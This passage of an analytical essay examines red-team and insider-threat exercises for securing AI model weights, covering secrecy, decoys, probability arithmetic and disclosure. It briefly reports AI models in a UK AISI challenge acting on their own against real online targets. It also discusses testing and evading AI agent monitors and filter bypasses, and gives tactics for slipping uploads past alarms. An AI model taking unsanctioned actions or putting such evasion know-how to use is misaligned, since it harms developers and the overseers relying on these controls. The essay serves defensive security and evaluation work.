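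Using an employee also makes a long exercise practical. If she spends two hours a week on the simulated theft for a year, she uses 104 hours, or less than three working weeks. A hired team of three uses 36 person-weeks in a 12-week exercise. The employee's exercise takes more staff time than her own hours, because the control team has to stay alert all year. Still, it is likely to teach a developer more about detecting insiders than the hired team's 12 weeks would.

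A slow exercise shows whether anybody notices a patient thief. A short exercise by skilled outsiders is better for finding technical gaps, and it produces results before the systems have changed.

### Whether to tell the defenders

Keeping the security team uninformed is as important here as in other exercises, but many more people might notice an insider and respond, including the employee's manager, her colleagues, the human resources department and the company's lawyers. If the developer tells the manager about the exercise, it can't test whether he would notice, but if it doesn't, he may spend weeks believing that someone he trusts is a thief.

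The reaction can also escalate quickly. Google referred Ding to the FBI within about a week of the tip, and agents broke down his door the next day. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) tells banks to halt a test immediately if the defenders have brought in the police or other outside parties and the control team couldn't prevent it. To keep a test from reaching that point, a developer should include on the control team a senior lawyer and someone from human resources, who would hear of any plan to suspend the employee or call the police. The employee should carry a letter that explains the exercise and have a telephone number that somebody answers at night.

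The exercise also raises a problem of consent, because the employee can agree to let investigators read her work messages, but the colleagues who wrote to her have not agreed. The developer can give these colleagues the same advance notice, prompt explanation and promise of no punishment that suit planted approval requests. It should also limit what investigators may read unless the control team approves more.

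An exercise can stay secret even if the defenders detect part of it. The ECB suggests either explaining what they found with a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or pausing until they have relaxed. It says that resuming with the same attack after a pause is a common mistake. In an insider exercise, the employee's own excuse is the natural cover story, and the control team should let her use it before inventing another.

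### Replaying the theft together

After a secret exercise, testers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) can work through the theft together, which is called purple teaming. Under the ECB's rules, this is a separate step after the replay of the attack, and the two sides choose the topics together. Topics can include steps the testers might have taken but didn't, alternative scenarios, and anything nobody could test earlier. The ECB warns that defenders may find it hard to switch from defending to cooperating.

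For each step of an insider theft, the group should establish whether the systems recorded it, whether the record raised an alarm, whether a person read the alarm, and what that person did. In Ding's case, the systems recorded the May 2022 uploads but raised no effective alarm. The December 2023 upload raised an alarm, and someone read it and acted, but closed the case too soon. A single verdict of "not detected" would have hidden that the first problem called for better software and the second for better investigations.

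Joint sessions also make it easy to try variations. In an afternoon, the tester can upload the same document as an original file, as a PDF made from notes, as a photograph of the screen and inside an encrypted archive, while the defenders check which versions raise an alarm. This test could have exposed the weakness that Ding used.

The defenders in these sessions are expecting an attack and watching the right screen. If an upload raises no alarm even then, the monitoring has a definite gap. If it does raise one, the developer knows only that detection is possible, and needs the secret exercise to find out whether a busy analyst would react during ordinary work.

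Catch-and-release is one of the ECB's last resorts for keeping a secret test going. The defenders report each detection over a dedicated channel, the testers confirm whether they caused it, and if so, the defenders unblock the account or machine. This suits the end of a simulated weight theft, when the tester has reached the file and the defenders keep interrupting the copying. It would spoil an investigation of an employee, because the investigators would learn who she is and that she has done nothing wrong.

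### Decoy files

Decoys such as RAND's honeypots should produce few false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. Even a single attempt to read a fake set of weights is therefore worth investigating, whereas a suspicious transfer is hard to pick out among six million uploads and downloads a day.

Many of the experts RAND consulted doubted that decoys work, but only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats, so the group's overall opinion is weak evidence about decoys meant for employees. Much of the disagreement may come from experts having different kinds of thieves in mind.

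A thief who has to search for the weights is fairly likely to touch a decoy. If the weights could plausibly be in any of 100 folders, five of which are decoys, a thief who opens ten at random has about a 42 percent chance of opening at least one decoy. Decoys are therefore useful against a criminal with a stolen account or a recruiter exploring the network. They are least useful against the employees who could most easily steal the weights, such as a research engineer who loads the real weights every morning. She has no need to search, so her chance of touching a decoy is close to zero.

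Decoys could still catch an engineer who wants something outside her own project, or who looks for a less closely watched copy. To do so, they have to look like something a colleague would have left behind, such as an old checkpoint on a research server. RAND's version, which no employee can access, is aimed at intruders.

An exercise can also test decoy files, which raise an alarm when opened. The testers may come across one without knowing that it exists, which shows whether it is in a place where thieves look. The control team can also open one deliberately to see whether anyone responds to the alarm, and how quickly. The developer should check how often honest employees and backup software set off the alarm in the past year. Before the exercise starts, it should also ask the employee who plays the thief whether she knows of any decoys, because if she can name them, other engineers probably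 can too.

### What no exercise reaches

An exercise doesn't test whether vetting would catch a malicious employee, because vetting happens before the exercise begins. A hired tester never went through the developer's hiring process as a candidate with something to hide, and an employee who plays the thief is honest, so her clean background check was correct. Vetting at hiring can also miss people who become malicious later. Jaros and colleagues note that people rarely join an organization intending to harm it, and Ding had been at Google for three years when he began uploading files. A developer can audit whether it completed its checks and repeats them, but these audits don't measure how many future thieves the checks would stop.

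An exercise also cannot show whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit an employee. A tester who offered an engineer money would learn only how she responds to one offer from a stranger. A real service can choose among hundreds of employees, spend years befriending one, or threaten somebody's family, and no responsible company would authorize testers to do that. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts how an attacker might obtain the techniques behind AI models. The experts rated threats from human intelligence as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. Techniques are easier to steal this way than weights, since an employee can reveal one in a conversation. But a service that has recruited an employee to describe techniques could also ask her to copy the weights. The report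 adds that some protections at its highest levels, which include vetting to government standards, may be impossible without a government's help.

Exercises cannot measure deterrence, because nobody can count the engineers who thought about stealing weights and decided that the risk was too great. Punishment varies widely. Ding's sentence was just under a year, while Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company in the Los Angeles area, received 46 months. The Department of Justice said the company's technology included systems for detecting missile launches. An engineer considering theft may care more about the chance of being caught than about the punishment. A developer can raise that chance, or at least its employees' estimate of it, by telling them that it runs these exercises.

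Some of the most useful measures come earlier still. Jaros and colleagues found that people who suffer a setback at work, such as a demotion, could turn against their employer. They recommended training managers who deliver such news to calm conflicts, and more research on how to bring people back into the workforce after serious discipline. Eric Lang argued in *Science-based Insights for Understanding & Mitigating Insider Threats* (2019) that human factors matter more than technology in dealing with insiders. He directed the Defense Department personnel research center that published the study, and such a center could be expected to take this view. Ding's case gives it some support, since Google had the logs but nobody asked the right question about them.

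Jaros and colleagues want security staff to make sure that people who lose their jobs keep neither their keys nor their passwords. This part of the work is easy to test. On a Friday afternoon, the developer can pretend to dismiss the employee who plays the thief. Every day for the next week, she can try her badge, laptop, cloud accounts and any software keys she created.

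## Judging how much the result supports

An exercise that gives testers inside access from the start measures how often theft succeeds with that access. Readers usually want to know the chance that a real attacker gets the weights. Estimating that chance from the exercise's result takes a little arithmetic and some assumptions that are easy to get wrong.

### From the testers' success rate to the chance of a theft

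Suppose a criminal group that attacks a developer gets into the network in half of its attempts. Once inside, it reaches the weights 30 percent of the time, and once it has reached them, it gets a usable copy out 10 percent of the time. With these invented figures, the chance that an attempt ends in a theft is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015

or 1.5 percent. Testers who start with an employee's laptop skip the first step, so they can only measure 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent. Testers who start on a server that holds the weights can only measure the last figure, 10 percent. A developer could truthfully publish 1.5, 3 or 10 percent for the same defenses, and readers need to know which one they are looking at. For a research engineer who already has permission to reach the weights, the relevant figure is closer to 10 percent, because the first two steps don't stand in her way.

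These figures also describe a single attempt. If 20 groups each tried once in a year, with independent 1.5 percent chances of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 26 percent.

The multiplication is correct only if each figure accounts for how the attacker reached that stage. Suppose the developer measured the 10 percent by giving testers an ordinary account on the server. A real intruder may have crossed the segmentation by taking over an administrator's account. If that account can raise the egress limit, the chance of getting a copy out may be 80 percent. The product is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 12 percent, eight times the original estimate. Even if only half the intruders who reach the weights arrive this way, the product is nearly 7 percent.

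The second team in this example started with less access than a successful intruder would have had by then, though neither team made a mistake. The team attacking the egress limit should therefore start with every account and password that the team crossing the segmentation collected.

People other than administrators can also have accounts that defeat several controls at once. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many layers of access control and encryption, someone in IT operations or the legal department may have "break glass" access, such as all the relevant encryption keys, for emergencies or legal compliance. RAND was particularly concerned about this route because some of these departments know little about technology and are easier to attack. An exercise plan should list these accounts and include at least one test that starts from one of them.

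A single setting can also disable two safeguards together. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is explains that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so those conversations never reached the later review. Multiplying the chance of getting past the filters by the chance of escaping the review would have badly underestimated the risk from that traffic.

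Multiplying probabilities also multiplies their uncertainty. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the chance that a well-resourced group would use a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. It gave a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group tries, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance that the group then uses the weapon within a decade. The lowest figures multiply to 1 in 200,000 and the highest to 1 in 500, a 400-fold range for a single group. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks several of the figures are too low and distrusts any argument that an event is unlikely because it needs several unlikely steps. A developer that estimates the chance of weight theft this way should publish a range for each step and the evidence for it.

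### Testing each layer as if the others had failed

RAND's rule that one failed layer counts as a failure of the whole system avoids much of this arithmetic, because nobody has to estimate how likely a thief is to reach that layer. A developer needs two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The rule is fair even to a developer with seven good layers out of eight, because extra layers are valuable only if they are independent. If each of eight layers lets through 20 percent of attacks, and they fail independently, about 3 attacks in a million get past all of them. But if one administrator's account can switch off all eight, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking it over, the total risk is about 1 percent, nearly 4,000 times higher. A ninth layer under the same account would hardly change it. A test that gives the testers this account would expose the problem at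 once.

RAND asks for four layers at SL4 because capable states have access to many zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. An attacker with 50 zero-days may have a spare for each layer, so defending against that attacker is very different from defending against one who has two. Zero-days can also stay useful for a long time. In a 2017 study that RAND cites, the median time between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it was five years.

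A security team may well object that testers who start with enough access always succeed. If the developer gives them the server, the decryption key and a fast connection, they will copy the weights however good the other defenses are. If any system would fail such a test, the developer learns nothing about its own defenses from failing it.

The objection is valid for that test, which left no control between the testers and the file. The solution is to give testers control of everything except the layer they are attacking. To test an egress limit, they would get full control of the server but not of the network equipment that enforces the limit. They could still fail, because under a hardware cap of 100 GB a year they would need two years to remove a 200 GB copy, whatever they did to the server. Before the exercise, the designer can check whether a control that worked as intended could stop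 testers who start with the planned access. If it couldn't, they have been given too much access.

Testers who beat the egress limit from the server have shown that the developer has one fewer independent layer than it claimed. The security team is also right that this doesn't show a theft is likely, since few attackers may ever reach the server. At the highest level, such results should be common. If each of eight layers has a 5 percent chance of failing its test, at least one will fail about a third of the time. The developer can repair the failed layer and test it again, but it shouldn't claim to have eight layers until that one passes.

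### How little a few failed attempts prove

When testers fail every attempt, a reader can calculate how high their true success rate could plausibly be. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. At any higher rate, n failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

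| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Testers could therefore fail three times against defenses that a thief would beat more than half the time. To support the 3 percent figure for an attacker who starts from a laptop, testers would have to fail about 100 times in a row, and no developer could afford that many attempts with human teams.

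Rare events are easy to miss in a small sample. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several AI models that had internet access, according to ai.rud.is. In ten of the runs, the models acted on their own against real targets online. If every run had the same chance of this, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had a more than 40 percent chance of missing it entirely.

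Perfect scores can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes an early test of an AI monitor that reviews the actions of the company's coding agents. Staff altered five real transcripts to include harmful actions, and the monitor caught all five, but its true detection rate could still be as low as 55 percent. The monitor also caught all 37 attacks in a simpler set, which puts the lower limit for attacks of that kind at about 92 percent. Anthropic published the sample sizes, so readers can do this calculation themselves.

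Real attempts are rarely independent, so a run of failures is usually weaker evidence than the table indicates. Suppose one technique works against a network, and 40 percent of testing teams know it. The chance that ten teams would all fail in one attempt each is only about 0.6 percent, but the chance that one team would fail in all ten of its attempts is 60 percent, because a team that doesn't know the technique at the first attempt probably won't know it by the tenth. Likewise, a hundred failures by one AI agent are strong evidence about that agent but much weaker evidence about a different one.

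Attempts also affect each other because defenders react to them. After catching the testers once, defenders may block the account, patch the flaw and watch more closely for a month, so the second attempt faces stronger defenses than a real thief would have. A developer learns more from a fixed budget by varying the team, the starting account and the time of year than by repeating one attempt.

A single failed attempt may be convincing evidence that a defense works if the testers had the network's design and can explain why they failed. For example, someone who has inspected a slow cable and confirmed that it is the only connection has better evidence about the egress limit than ten teams that failed for unknown reasons. An explanation is less convincing when the defense depends on a person's judgment or on complicated software, because the next attempt may go differently.

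### Why results go out of date

A developer's network can change a great deal in a year, so the results of an exercise can go out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data center physical security and platform security to its roadmap because it was building more of its own data centers and running more software directly on physical servers. It also planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. An exercise from 2025 could not have tested facilities that didn't exist yet. The weaknesses it found may also be outdated, because a route that testers used in 2025 may not reach an isolated environment.

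If small changes to the infrastructure have a 3 percent chance each month of accidentally opening a new route to the weights, the chance that at least one opens within a year is about 31 percent. Anthropic partly addresses this by running automatic tests, where appropriate, when engineers change the infrastructure. These tests check, for example, that two machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic still can't. They confirm that one part of an old result still holds, but they don't look for routes that nobody has thought of.

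Attackers' abilities and incentives also change. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protecting weights to become harder because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenses are maturing. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it blocks other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, such as training another model to imitate its answers.

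Anthropic's work suggests how quickly automation can change what testers accomplish in a given time. By October 2026, the company had built an automated system to look for ways past its biological weapons filters. It compared the system with people who had searched for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people had taken weeks to months. Stealing weights is a different task, but if automation speeds it up similarly, 12 weeks of human effort in an old report may correspond to a few days of a current attacker's time.

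### Three invented reports

A developer might report that testers with a recruiter's laptop tried for 12 weeks and did not reach the weights. This result is relevant to claims about employees without access to the weights and about criminals who hijack such an employee's account. If the testers also had the network design and can show that firewalls refused every connection they tried, the result is fairly good evidence that segmentation worked on those routes. On its own, it shows only that one team failed once, and it gives no reason to think that a research engineer would fail too.

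A more dramatic report might read, "Testers on a production server copied out the stand-in weights, but the security team detected them within two hours." Whether that was soon enough depends on the copying speed. At 100 MB a second, a 200 GB copy takes only 33 minutes, so the team may have noticed almost an hour and a half too late. At 10 MB a second, it takes five and a half hours, which would have left the team three and a half hours to cut the connection. Since the testers did get the file out, the report should make clear whether nobody cut the connection in time or the control team told the defenders to let the copying continue.

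The reader also needs to know when the two hours began. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several models, including one that was not generally available. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the restricted model had been reachable for roughly two weeks. Nobody accessed the weights. A response time measured from when the company finds out can be short even if a theft lasted for days.

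The successful copy counts heavily against a claim that a thief on that server would probably fail. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 percent, but a developer that wants to blame bad luck should repeat the test. The report doesn't show how likely anyone is to reach the server. With the invented figures from earlier, an egress limit that never works would raise the chance of theft from 1.5 to 15 percent per attempt, so the other controls would still stop most attackers.

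An exercise report might state, "Testers with a researcher's credential could not copy the weights, because multi-party authorization blocked every attempt," but later disclose that the testers had only one credential and that no approver received a request from them. That result supports a claim about the approval software, but not a claim about a dishonest researcher, who would ask a colleague to approve the copy.

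The colleague may not look closely. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic described how its employees review commands that its coding agent wants to run. This review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop being careful. Approving a colleague's access to model weights is a rarer and more serious decision, so people may take more care over it, but only a test of real approvers would show whether they do.

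### What Anthropic has disclosed

Outsiders seldom get even as much information as these invented reports contain. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group that works on SL5, noted that AI developers' security levels are not public. She estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were much further behind. This is an informed opinion, but readers can't check it against any test.

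In its published accounts of weight security, Anthropic describes its plans and controls in some detail but says very little about test results. In October 2024, it planned to have outside red teams simulate insider threats and to plant fake model weights as bait. In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, it said that it had used red-team exercises to simulate attacks and find oversights, and that outside audits had led to important suggestions for improving the design of its controls. It did not disclose where any of the testers started, how many attempts they made or whether they reached the weights.

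The appendix on weight security in the February 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls but no test results. Part of its description of the approval rule is redacted, and the redaction could hide an exception, a strength or a technical detail. The long ai.rud.is summary of the August report mentions no attempt to steal weights. Neither account discloses the result of a weight-theft test that started with inside access.

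The closest published case concerned the monitoring of AI agents. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system from inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to ai.rud.is. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and later published some of the findings (METR, 2026). This is good evidence that a frontier developer can let an outsider attack its internal systems and let the public learn something about the outcome, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone could steal the weights.

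A small omission can make a test seem broader than it was. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected the document to make clear that red-teamers had tested one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. Readers could similarly mistake a test of one server's egress limit for a test of every route by which weights could be stolen.

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. But the comparison between its automated system and the human bounty hunters reported the number of tests, the results and the time taken without explaining how to get past the filters, and a developer could report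 an insider exercise the same way.

An outside reviewer can examine the details that have to stay secret. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public evidence it had used and separately described the nonpublic evidence Anthropic had shared, so readers could see what its opinion was based on. Another METR review (2026) covered the February Risk Report's section on automated research, so it doesn't help in judging the ten security controls.

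Anthropic can already arrange a review of those controls. Since April 2026, its Trust has had the authority to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The company has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, and plans to publish a policy proposal on the subject by December 15, 2026. An embedded evaluator could watch an insider exercise from start to finish without relying on the company's summary.

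### The facts an outsider needs

An outsider who wants to judge an exercise at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other developer needs the following facts.

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The security claim, including the attacker and the access | Determines what would count for or against it |
| The dates, and major changes to the systems since then | Shows how much of the result is still current |
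| The starting position, permissions and knowledge of the testers | Shows which conditional chance they measured |
| Every leg-up, and every request for access that the developer refused | Separates what the testers achieved from what they received |
| The sites, routes and systems that the exercise left out | Prevents readers from applying the result to untested copies of the weights |
| The testers' skills, tools, working time and employer | Allows a comparison with the attacker in the claim |
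| The number of attempts and of different teams, including failures | Allows readers to calculate how much a run of failures proves |
| How far the testers got, how much data they took out, and what stopped them | Distinguishes a strong control from a lack of time |
| When copying began, when a person recognized the attack, and when it stopped | Shows whether detection came early enough |
| Which defenders knew, and how many real approvers received requests | Shows whether the exercise tested people as well as software |
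| Accounts or settings that can disable more than one control | Shows whether the layers are independent |
| What the developer repaired, and whether testers tried again | Shows whether an old weakness remains |
| Who reviewed the result, and which evidence they saw | Shows how far readers have to trust the developer |

Most of these facts are safe to publish in general terms. A thief learns little from the fact that two teams each spent 12 weeks with a researcher's permissions and extracted 3 percent of the file. The exact alert threshold, the name of an account that can disable two controls, or an unrepaired flaw would help a thief much more, so the developer should show these only to the reviewer. The reviewer can then state publicly whether any account could disable more than one layer, without naming the account.

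The developer should also disclose how many exercises it ran in the same period. If the defenders have an even chance of winning each exercise, a developer that runs five has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one win to publish. Readers who see only that one can't tell whether the other four ended in theft. The developer can remove this doubt by telling the reviewer about each exercise before it starts and agreeing to publish the outcome, after a delay for repairs if the testers win.
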